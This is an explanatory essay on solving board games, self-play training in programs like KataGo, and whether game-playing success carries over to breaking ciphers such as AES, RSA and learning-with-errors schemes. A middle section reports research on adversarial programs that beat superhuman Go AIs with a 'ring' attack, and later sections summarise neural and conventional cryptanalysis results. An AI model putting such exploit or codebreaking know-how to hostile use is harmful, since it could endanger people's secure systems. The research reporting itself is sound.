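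Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta weakly solved checkers, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but they didn't need to examine most of them. They worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. A position with one piece is a trivial win, and they used those results to work out the positions with two pieces, and so on up to ten. They then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions, which required examining only about 10¹⁴ more.

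The forward search could be this small because a proof that Black can at least draw must cover every move White might make, but only one adequate reply to each. If players have ten options at every turn and a game lasts 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ possible games, but a proof may need to look at only about 10¹⁰ of them.

The project to solve checkers began in 1989. Its program, Chinook, was much stronger than any person by 1996, more than a decade before the proof. People had confused playing well with solving since before the project began. In 1963 Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a single game against a capable player, and as people exaggerated the story, some claimed that checkers was "solved".

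Takizawa (2023) next claimed, in the single-author preprint *Othello is Solved*, that Othello is also a draw. The game has about 10²⁸ positions, and the proof required searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ of them. Takizawa published the programs and the raw results so that others could check them. He describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because his software still needs a lot of computation to find the right move in some positions. It will never lose, but after an opponent's blunder it may only draw where a perfect player would win. A strong solution would fix this, but it is a far bigger task. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, tried to list every position that can arise on a smaller 6-by-6 board and ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10¹² of them.

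| Game | Positions | Programs ahead of the best people since | Perfect play leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | mid-1990s | a draw (2007) |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | late 1990s | a draw (claimed in 2023) |
| Chess | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | around 2000 | unknown |
| Go | about 10¹⁷⁰ | about 2016 | unknown |

Chess remains unsolved. Complete tables exist only for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next major game to be solved, though he thinks this could require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

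Go is much further from being solved. The full board has 361 points, and Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, report solutions for boards of up to 30 points. Their program solves the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes, while the previous best program took more than five hours. They used a common computer Go rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position, whereas most previous solutions used a simpler rule about repetition. On a 4-by-7 board, this change reduces Black's winning margin from 28 points to 12, so a solution holds only for the exact rules it assumes.

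For Go on a 9-by-9 board, players still rely on evaluations from strong programs, which can change in a way that a proven result can't. A forum post, *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), describes a new edition of opening evaluations by KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Most lines that KataGo had rated as drawn stayed that way, but its evaluations of some other lines changed a lot.

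### How self-play improves a program

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. It had learned partly from records of human games. The following year its successor AlphaZero began with random moves and nothing but the rules, and it became stronger than any person at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. KataGo learns in much the same way:

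1. A neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, which is its guess at what a strong player would choose, and an estimate of the chance of winning.
2. The program uses the network to search. It follows a possible line of play, preferring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network estimates the chance of winning there, and the program updates its average for every move along the line.
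3. After several hundred such lines, the program plays a move, favouring the ones it explored most.
4. It plays both sides like this until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
5. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the choices the search made and its estimates are closer to the actual results.
6. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

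Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 10 percent. The search finds a strong reply to A, so A's average falls, and 500 of the 800 lines go through B. Training then raises the network's probability for B towards 500 out of 800, or about 62 percent. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives B a high probability from the start, and the search can look further ahead. Over millions of games, the network learns much of what the search had to work out. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a KataGo network playing its first guess without search was about as good as one of the top 100 players in Europe.

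Each part of the procedure requires something of the task:

- **Exact rules.** The search has to know which position follows each move, or its lines of play will drift away from reality.
- **Unlimited cheap trials.** AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself to learn chess.
- **A clear result.** Without a definite winner, there is nothing for the estimates to move towards.
- **Informative neighbours.** The network sees only a minute fraction of the possible positions, so it has to judge a new one by its resemblance to others.

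Networks of this kind can also help solve games. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes attempts to prove who wins a simplified version of Go on a 7-by-7 board, where White only has to keep one group of stones alive. Researchers trained a network in AlphaZero's style to predict how much work a proof would take instead of who would win. The solver uses these predictions to decide where to look first, but every step still needs an ordinary proof, so a bad prediction slows the solver down without making the answer wrong.

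### Beating KataGo with bad Go

During a game, only more search can correct KataGo's bad guesses. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, and it learned only from games against KataGo. It was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker still won 72 percent.

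The attacker is generally bad at Go and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it can no longer save the ring. Human experts have learned to use this attack without a computer's help and can beat several superhuman programs with it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other programs vulnerable to the same attack.

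Wang and colleagues say that KataGo was bound to have weak spots because optimal play in such a complex game is intractable. This is very plausible, although the theorems about growing boards don't prove it for a board of fixed size. It was less predictable that finding the weak spots would take fairly little compute, or that they would include mistakes amateurs easily avoid.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For one, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the team trained new attackers against the updated versions. For another, the team alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. Both repairs worked well against the attacks used in training, but new attackers could still beat the repaired systems. One figure in the table, for the December 2023 version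 at its higher search setting, comes from the team's plain-language account, *Beyond the Board*. They estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move.

| KataGo version | Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on examples | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on examples | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
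| December 2023, trained on examples | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on more examples | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture, because that would repeat an earlier position. KataGo trained with the rule against repetition, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

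The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The new program played at professional level but still lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions in which its usual play fails. Those positions look misleadingly similar to familiar ones, so the network's estimates are wrong, and the search goes wrong because it relies on them.

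KataGo's lead over people in ordinary play is also smaller than many had thought. Some analysts had suggested that the best professionals might need a head start of six stones. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a head start of only two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). That head start was worth an estimated 18.5 points, and Shin won the deciding game by 11.5, so by this measure he lost only about seven points to KataGo over 221 moves. But before the match, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", and afterwards he wasn't confident that he could consistently win with two stones.

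### The extrapolation argument

People drew broad conclusions from narrow successes long before AlphaGo. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They had helped write a program that used heuristics to prove theorems in elementary logic, and they expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people do. No computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997.

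Claude Shannon had been more cautious in his 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He hoped chess would act as a "wedge" for attacking more important problems of a similar kind, such as translating languages and designing circuits, but he set no date.

AlphaGo renewed such hopes. Announcing the program in January 2016, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stressed that Go has more positions than there are atoms in the universe. He hoped that AlphaGo's general-purpose methods could one day help with problems like climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Others have turned this sort of hope into an argument:

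1. Go has far too many positions for any computer to search.
2. Machines nevertheless learned to play it better than people.
3. Other problems, such as breaking ciphers, are hard because they too have enormous search spaces.
4. So machines will soon solve those problems as well.

The mistake is in the third step, which treats the size of a search space as a measure of difficulty. Fraenkel (2006) used the game of nim to show that it isn't. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps contain 3, 5 and 7 counters, which are 011, 101 and 111 in binary. The left and middle columns each contain two 1s, but the right column contains three. A player wins by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column, which is possible here by taking one counter from the heap of 7. Any move by the opponent will then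 make at least one column odd, and the player can always make them all even again. With 100 heaps of up to 1,000 counters, nim has about 10³⁰⁰ positions, vastly more than Go, but a patient child could still use this method to play perfectly with pencil and paper.

Fraenkel thinks chess is unlikely to have a simple strategy like this, partly because the generalised game is EXPTIME-complete. We can't call chess hard just because it has many positions, but there are other reasons to think it is.

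Nim is also surprisingly difficult for programs that learn as AlphaZero did. In 2022 Bei Zhou and Søren Riis found that such programs could master small games but learned much less well as the number of heaps grew. Adding a single counter to one heap can turn a won position into a lost one, so a program can't judge a position by its resemblance to others. A method that reached superhuman level at Go can therefore do poorly at a game that is far easier to solve. Resemblance doesn't help in guessing the secret key of a good cipher either, because a nearly correct key is no more use than a random one, even though a typical key has only about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

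A more careful version of the argument is that machines can learn to do a task well if it has exact rules, a clear result and trials that take little time and effort, and if similar attempts tend to have similar results. That is reasonable, but it covers far fewer tasks. A company choosing a strategy can't replay the year a million times, and a doctor may wait a decade to learn whether a treatment worked. Machines may still be able to do a task that lacks one of these features, but AlphaGo's success is little evidence that they can. AlphaFold later fulfilled part of Hassabis's hope, but not through self-play.

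Games also count against the opposite argument, that computational hardness protects human jobs. Gwern quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who reasoned that people working on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", because some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. Myhrvold then gave chess and Go as examples of what machines do well. Gwern replies that these games are hard in exactly the way Myhrvold expected to protect mathematicians, and that they "have already fallen". This is a good answer, since machines overtook people in both games without making them any less hard. But the games have fallen only in the sense that programs beat people, which is all that winning at Go requires. Someone who wants a proof or a decryption key needs a correct one, and can't use one that is merely better than a rival's.

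### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Defenders of the extrapolation argument can reply that self-improvement has already spread well beyond games, because researchers have found ways to give other tasks the features that Go has naturally. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices by playing a single-player game in which each move adds a step to an algorithm and shorter algorithms score better. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found an algorithm that uses 47 multiplications. The previous best, from 1969, needed 49.

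Language models now learn in a similar way. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this process alone had raised an existing language model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. Test suites can check software in the same way, and proof-verification programs can check formal mathematical proofs. AlphaZero started from random moves, but these models have already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, so even their first attempts somewhat favor promising approaches.

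This is a strong reply to the claim that AlphaGo's methods work only on board games, and it supports forecasts of rapid progress in programming and mathematics much better than the number of positions in Go does. The argument is weaker where the check is incomplete, because a program can pass every test in a suite and still be wrong in cases nobody thought to test. Similarly, KataGo could beat every opponent it met in training and still misjudge a ring of stones.

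Much human work, such as managing a team or deciding which research question is worth asking, can't be checked automatically. Models might still improve at this work if the skills they learn on checkable tasks carry over, and developers are investing heavily in the expectation that they will. Measuring how well models do this work would give far better evidence of whether those skills carry over than any comparison with Go.

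## What breaking a cipher requires

Codebreaking has most of the features that made Go suitable for self-play. Cryptographers assume that attackers know how a cipher works and lack only the key. An attacker can quickly try a key on an intercepted message and see whether the output makes sense. But in a good cipher, similar keys don't give similar results. To ensure this, cryptographers need a kind of hardness that NP-completeness doesn't provide.

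### Hard for everyone except the owner

If a program could decrypt one message in a thousand, nobody would trust the cipher, even if the other 999 took longer than the age of the universe. A proof of NP-hardness can't rule out such a program, because it concerns only the worst case. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that the attacker's worst case is the defender's best case, so a defender has to plan for the messages that are easiest to decrypt.

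Cryptographers therefore need average-case hardness, which is a property of a problem together with a way of drawing instances at random. Leonid Levin, who had reached a result equivalent to Cook's theorem, founded the general theory in the 1980s. Let T(x) be the number of steps an algorithm takes on instance x. In Levin's definition, the algorithm is fast on average if, for some fixed ε > 0, the average of T(x)^ε over instances of size n grows no faster than n. Then at most a fraction of about n/t^ε of the instances take more than t steps. With n = 100 and ε = 1/2, at most about one instance in 10,000 takes more than a trillion steps.

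Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, explains this as a contest between someone who sets problems and someone who solves them. If a problem is easy on average, finding a hard instance by random sampling takes so long that the setter has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver. Users of a cipher need a much larger advantage, because they have to produce in a fraction of a second an instance that would take an attacker billions of years to solve.

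A one-way function gives them this advantage. It is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. More exactly, a polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x), but for every polynomial-time program M and every constant c,

Pr[f(M(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough. Here x is a random string of n bits, and M may toss coins. M succeeds if it finds any input that gives the right output, even if it isn't the original x. A function that some program could invert one time in a million, however large n became, wouldn't qualify. The best-known candidate is multiplying two large random primes. As Aaronson notes, most cryptography on the internet relies on the gap between multiplying and factoring.

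A public-key cipher also needs a trapdoor, a secret that makes the function easy to invert. In RSA, the published key contains the product of two primes, and the primes are the trapdoor.

Hard instances with known solutions are surprisingly difficult to create. Suppose the dinner host wants to publish random rules, each with three alternatives, that only she can satisfy. She secretly chooses a guest list and publishes only rules that it obeys. For any three guests there are eight possible rules, and her list obeys seven. If Anna is one of the three, four of those seven rules agree with the list about her and three disagree. With enough rules, an attacker can work out the list by counting how often the rules mention each guest as coming and how often as staying away.

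Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, hoped that the theory of NP-completeness would supply one-way functions if researchers could extend it beyond the worst case. Hellman and Ralph Merkle soon built a cipher on a version of the knapsack problem. The instances needed a hidden structure so that the key's owner could decrypt messages, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a way to exploit that structure in polynomial time without solving the knapsack problem in general. The public-key ciphers that lasted relied on problems like factoring, which nobody has proved NP-complete but which seems hard for almost all products of two large random primes. In 1995 the theorist Christos Papadimitriou called it common knowledge that NP-completeness was "largely irrelevant to public-key cryptography".

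### Five possible worlds

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that are compatible with what we know. He illustrated them with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss. To do this, Grouse needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show to the class.

| World | How hard NP problems are | Which ciphers are possible | Can Grouse humiliate Gauss? |
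|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | All are easy (P = NP, or nearly so) | Almost none | No |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding them is also hard | Almost none | Only after a very long search for a problem |
| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Almost none | No, because Grouse can't solve the problem either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Ciphers for people who already share a secret | Yes |
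| Cryptomania | One-way functions exist, and strangers can agree on a secret in public | Public-key ciphers as well | Yes, and he can tell the other pupils the answer in front of Gauss |

("Almost" allows for one-time pads, which are secure in every world but need a key as long as all the messages together.)

Impagliazzo thought that Algorithmica would also transform artificial intelligence. A computer could find the simplest program that matched a human expert's examples, and so learn any human task that a reasonably simple program can do. It could learn to imitate a cipher in the same way, from a few messages and their encrypted versions.

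Heuristica would be less convenient than it sounds, because solving one problem often leads to another. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and someone spends a day thinking up the first problem and two days solving it. The second problem grows out of that solution, so it has taken three days to think up and will take six to solve. The total time triples with each problem, so the tenth would take over a century to solve.

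Pessiland has neither general problem-solving methods nor useful ciphers, and Impagliazzo calls it the worst of all possible worlds. Even there, a machine could learn the behaviour of an unknown efficient program from examples in polynomial time on average. It couldn't do this in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, where someone can use a one-way function to build a program whose behaviour looks random to any efficient observer.

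All five worlds remain possible. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out at most Algorithmica and would not settle whether any cipher is secure. Aaronson makes a similar point about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. If such generators exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that they exist.

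Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* reports progress on excluding Pessiland. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass studied the problem of finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. They proved that one-way functions exist if this problem is hard on average and don't exist if it is easy on average. Excluding Pessiland would still require showing that if this problem is easy on average, so is every problem in NP. Most researchers believe we live in Cryptomania.

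### Three ciphers and their keys

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. A might become Q and B might become F. There are 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. Newspaper readers still solve these ciphers with a pencil, because they can find the key one piece at a time. About one letter in eight of ordinary English is an E, so the most common letter in the message probably stands for E. A common three-letter word ending in it is probably "the", which gives T and H. Each correct guess makes the next one easier. A solver who has mixed up only N and S would read "meet me at the ntatios at tes" and see at once what to change.

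A computer can break a simple substitution cipher without a dictionary. It starts with a random key and repeatedly swaps two letters in it, keeping each swap that gives the decrypted text more letter combinations common in English. For a message of a few hundred letters, several thousand swaps are usually enough.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has only 2⁵⁶ keys, over five billion times fewer than the substitution cipher. But there was no comparable way to find a DES key piece by piece. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a DES challenge by brute force. Its machine, which cost less than $250,000, tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. Mitsuru Matsui had published a cleverer attack in 1993, but it needed some 70 terabytes of encrypted data for which the attacker already had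 the original text, while trying every key needed hardly any.

AES-128, a version of the cipher that replaced DES, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Its designers made sure that changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, in a way that looks random. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right therefore produces the same kind of gibberish as a random key.

A computer that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would take 2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ years, to search every AES-128 key. This speed is higher than an attacker could reach with the fastest supercomputer. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena et al., 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the number of basic operations that machine performs each second, and testing a key takes many operations.

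| Cipher | Keys | Time to try them all | Most practical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple substitution | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 13 years | Pencil and paper |
| DES | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.07 seconds | Trying every key |
| AES-128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years | None known |

On average, the attacker would find the AES key halfway through the search, after about 5 trillion years, or nearly 400 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need over 5 million years. The best published shortcut against the full cipher only reduces the work by a factor of about four.

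### Why success at games doesn't carry over

A program learning Go gets useful feedback from the start, because even when two copies play at random, one wins, and its moves were on average slightly better. A program guessing AES keys at random would need about 10³⁸ attempts before its first success, and it could learn nothing from the earlier failures because they would all look the same.

AES also doesn't make mistakes that a program could exploit, but the people who use it do. Lance Fortnow notes in a 2022 article for Communications of the ACM that successful attacks on secure systems usually exploit bad implementations, weak random number generators or human error, and rarely break the cryptography. An AI that is good at finding such weaknesses could read many secret messages without making progress on the underlying mathematics.

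Finally, cipher designers look for patterns that could help an attacker and remove them, whereas nobody designed Go to prevent people from learning it. The IBM team behind DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method that tracks how a small difference between two messages spreads during encryption. They chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it more than ten years before academic researchers published the method. Before choosing AES, the US standards agency NIST published 15 candidates and let cryptographers around the world attack them for about two years.

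None of this proves that AES is secure. The case for AES is mainly that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. In 1955 the mathematician John Nash wrote to the National Security Agency that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the average work needed to find the key should grow exponentially with the key's length. He added that he couldn't prove it and didn't expect anyone else to.

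### Neural networks against shortened ciphers

Researchers have also trained neural networks to attack ciphers directly. Most modern ciphers repeat a simple scrambling step, called a round, using a different part of the key each time. Researchers often measure progress by how many rounds they can break.

Gohr (2019), in *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 using Deep Learning*, attacked shortened versions of Speck32/64, a small cipher designed by the National Security Agency. The full cipher has 22 rounds and a 64-bit key. Gohr encrypted many pairs of messages that differed in a fixed way, and trained a network to tell the encrypted pairs from random ones. To find a key, the attack guesses the part used in the last round, undoes that round and gives the result to the network. If the guess is right, the network is more likely to recognise the pairs. Some wrong guesses also produce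 distinctive responses from the network, which help to choose the next guess.

Shortened Speck therefore gives partial credit, as the substitution cipher does, but less with each added round. Gohr's networks were correct about 93 percent of the time for 5 rounds, 79 percent for 6, 62 percent for 7 and 51 percent for 8, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The attack combines these networks with conventional techniques that cover several more rounds. Gohr's code, published as *deep speck*, includes an 11-round attack and settings for a practical 12-round attack.

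*Conditional Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 13 rounds. Its attack takes about 2⁴⁸ steps and succeeds 21 percent of the time. An earlier conventional attack on 13 rounds took about 2⁵⁷ steps, so the networks were a real improvement. But conventional methods had already reached 14 of the cipher's 22 rounds, though that attack took nearly as many steps as trying every key. Other researchers later worked out what Gohr's network had detected and matched its accuracy without a neural network.

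Results on other small ciphers are similar. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) describes networks that recognise the output of 11 rounds of Simon and 15 rounds of Simeck, both of which have 32 rounds in full. These networks need messages encrypted under two keys with a known relationship, which a well-designed system never provides. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) presents an attack on 19 rounds of the longest-key version of the cipher SKINNY, which has 40 or 56 rounds depending on the block size. Even against this shortened cipher, the attack is only about 2.5 times faster than trying every key.

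### Learning with errors

Some newer public-key ciphers rely on a problem called learning with errors, which sounds well suited to machine learning. Someone has a secret list of numbers, such as (1, 0, 1, 1). They draw a random list, such as (5, 11, 14, 9), multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results to get 5 + 14 + 9 = 28. They then add a small random error, say 1, and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 17, 29 becomes 12. They publish the random list and the 12, and repeat this with many other random lists. The attacker tries to find the secret list from the published numbers.

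Gaussian elimination would find the secret quickly if there were no errors, and so would linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a line to noisy data, if there were no wrap-around. With both, no known method is fast for long lists. Oded Regev, who introduced the problem in 2005, showed that a fast method for solving random instances would let a quantum computer quickly solve even the worst cases of certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions. NP-completeness doesn't give this kind of guarantee, although nobody has shown that those grid problems are NP-hard.

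Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SALSA*, trained a transformer to predict the published total from the random list. Once its predictions are better than chance, the attacker can change one entry of the list by half the modulus and check whether the prediction moves. If it does, that entry of the secret is 1, and if not, it is 0. The attack found secrets of up to 128 entries, but only if they were sparse, with as few as three 1s. There are 341,376 secrets of that length with three 1s, so a computer could have tried them all.

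Later versions first use a conventional technique, lattice reduction, to combine the published examples into new ones in which many of the random numbers are small. This prevents most of the wrap-around, which is hard for transformers to learn. Alfarano and colleagues improved the attack further by using more training data and showing the model the same examples many times. Making the model bigger didn't help in their tests, which covered only three secrets.

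The table compares Kyber, a cipher that NIST standardised in 2024, with their results for secrets made of 0s and 1s. A larger modulus makes the problem easier. For the attacks, the last column gives the largest number of nonzero entries in any recovered secret.

| | Entries in the secret | Size of the modulus | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarano and colleagues | 256 | 12 bits | 14 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 256 | 20 bits | 70 |
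| Alfarano and colleagues | 512 | 28 bits | 12 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 512 | 41 bits | 75 |
| Kyber, smallest standard version | 512 | 12 bits | about 352 |

These attacks are far more efficient than brute force, which would take about 10²² attempts to find a secret with 14 nonzero entries out of 256. But the secrets with the most nonzero entries were recovered using moduli far bigger than Kyber's. In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested a neural attack and a conventional one on Kyber's actual size and modulus. The attacks recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours, but fewer than one in 10²³⁰ real Kyber keys is that sparse. The attacks did much better when a poor random number generator had produced the lists, which again shows how much depends on the implementation.

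It is also unclear how much the neural network contributes. *NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) replaced the transformer with a form of linear regression that treats wrapped-around totals as outliers. After careful lattice reduction, this much simpler method also recovered sparse secrets at one of Kyber's standard sizes. However, Alfarano and colleagues report that their attack outperforms conventional ones with similar computing resources.

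The attacks matter more for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. To save time, some of these systems use sparse secrets, in which as few as 64 of 32,768 entries are nonzero. No neural attack has worked on secrets nearly that long, but designers who are worried can use denser secrets, which make programs slower.

### Strong learning and secure ciphers together

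Fortnow argues that computers are giving us much of what people expected from P = NP while cryptography survives. In 2009 he wrote that if P = NP, recognising images, understanding language and translating it would become easy. By 2022 phones did all of these fairly well, DeepMind had made its breakthrough on protein folding, and a team had found a walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no tour was shorter. Yet attackers had made little progress against ciphers beyond searching for keys that were too short. Fortnow calls the world we seem to be heading for "Optiland".

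Optiland has both fast methods for NP problems and secure ciphers. Impagliazzo's result rules out that combination only if the methods work on nearly all instances from any source that a computer can efficiently simulate, including one built to produce hard problems. Fortnow explains the difference by who picks the problem. Cryptographers can choose problems that are as hard as possible and let others test them for years, while problems from nature and industry are rarely the hardest cases. Optiland may therefore just be Cryptomania as seen by someone who mostly meets easy instances.

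This undermines the extrapolation argument for ciphers. If P = NP in a practical sense, machines could both learn most human skills and break nearly every cipher. But machines that learn human skills won't necessarily break ciphers, because they may have learned those skills without a general method for NP problems. For the same reason, secure ciphers are no evidence against human-level AI. Fortnow suspects that we will never have artificial general intelligence "in the strong sense", even if P = NP. But by this he means something like true comprehension or consciousness, which the forecasts described earlier don't require.

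Demis Hassabis of DeepMind makes a similar distinction. In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, he conjectured that a learning program on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He reasons that natural things have structure because a process such as evolution selected them. AlphaFold is his main example. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he named factoring large numbers as a possible exception. He said that if the numbers contain no pattern to learn, factoring them requires brute force, or perhaps a quantum computer.

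One protein program is limited evidence for such a bold conjecture. The conjecture also needs a clear definition of "nature". A large quantum computer would be a physical system like any other, and it could factor numbers quickly using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. If its behaviour counts as a natural pattern, the conjecture implies that ordinary computers can factor quickly too. If not, Hassabis needs to explain why protein folding counts and the quantum computer's behaviour doesn't.

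TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* treats the conjecture as a warning that ciphers may fall sooner than expected. Its author, Andersen Cheng, has a commercial interest in that warning because he founded a company that sells quantum-resistant encryption. The conjecture gives the warning little support, given the exception for factoring. Cheng's better argument doesn't require a network to learn a cipher from examples. He expects AI to help human codebreakers as chess programs help grandmasters, by searching decades of mathematics for ideas that nobody has thought to combine. He concedes that AI hasn't yet cracked any keys. Still, cipher designers can remove only the patterns that they or their colleagues have noticed, and the failures of neural networks on full-strength ciphers are weak evidence of whether an AI that reasons about mathematics could find a pattern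 they missed.

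## Unproven hardness assumptions and the attacks AI has found

A hardness assumption is in effect a bet that no shortcut is good enough to let an attacker break a cipher without searching its keys. If no such shortcut exists, even a superhuman mathematician can't find one. But if one does exist, the cipher has survived only because nobody has found it, and a better researcher, human or machine, may do so.

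People have found such shortcuts without AI. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven took less than an hour on one ordinary computer to break SIKE, a cipher that NIST was considering as a standard. Their attack did not change the number of possible keys. Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* traces it to a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 without cryptography in mind.

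In 2026 AI systems produced, or helped produce, several results about ciphers. Some made known methods run faster, and some exposed a weakness in one scheme or one way of using it. Others improved the proven guarantee on an algorithm's running time, or gave cryptographers less reason to trust an assumption. These kinds of results have very different consequences for anyone who relies on a cipher.

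### Faster use of known methods

In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition, the company behind the AI programming agent Devin, announced that he had factored RSA-260. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number (about 862 bits) from an old public factoring challenge, where the previous record was a 250-digit number factored in 2020. According to Root.cz, Lu used the number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. Devin agents helped him move the most computationally demanding parts of an existing program onto graphics processors (GPUs), tune it and organise the runs. Lu stresses that this was not a new mathematical attack.

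The sieve is an elaborate version of a trick that works on small numbers. Suppose we want to factor 1,649. The square of 41 is 1,681, which is 32 more than 1,649, and the square of 43 is 1,849, which is 200 more. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder after division by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, 114² − 80² must be a multiple of 1,649. It equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. Neither 34 nor 194 is a multiple of 1,649, so each must contain one of its factors. 34 is 2 × 17, 194 is 2 × 97, and 17 × 97 = 1,649.

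For a large number, most of the work is finding leftovers like 32 and 200 that split into small primes. Lu's program collected 8.3 billion different relations of this kind, which took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 GPU-days (days of running one graphics processor) that the whole job needed. It then solved a system of equations with 656 million rows to find a combination that multiplies to a square, which took another 467 GPU-days. Preparing the sieve took the rest. Lu puts the cost at about $414,000 and estimates that his sieving was ten times cheaper than any publicly done before.

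Also in September, the Anthropic security engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help factor an 896-bit challenge number. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips and didn't yield a faster way to break modern encryption either.

Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits. To estimate how far away they are, we can use the number field sieve's growth formula. Leaving out lower-order terms, factoring a number N takes about

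exp( (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

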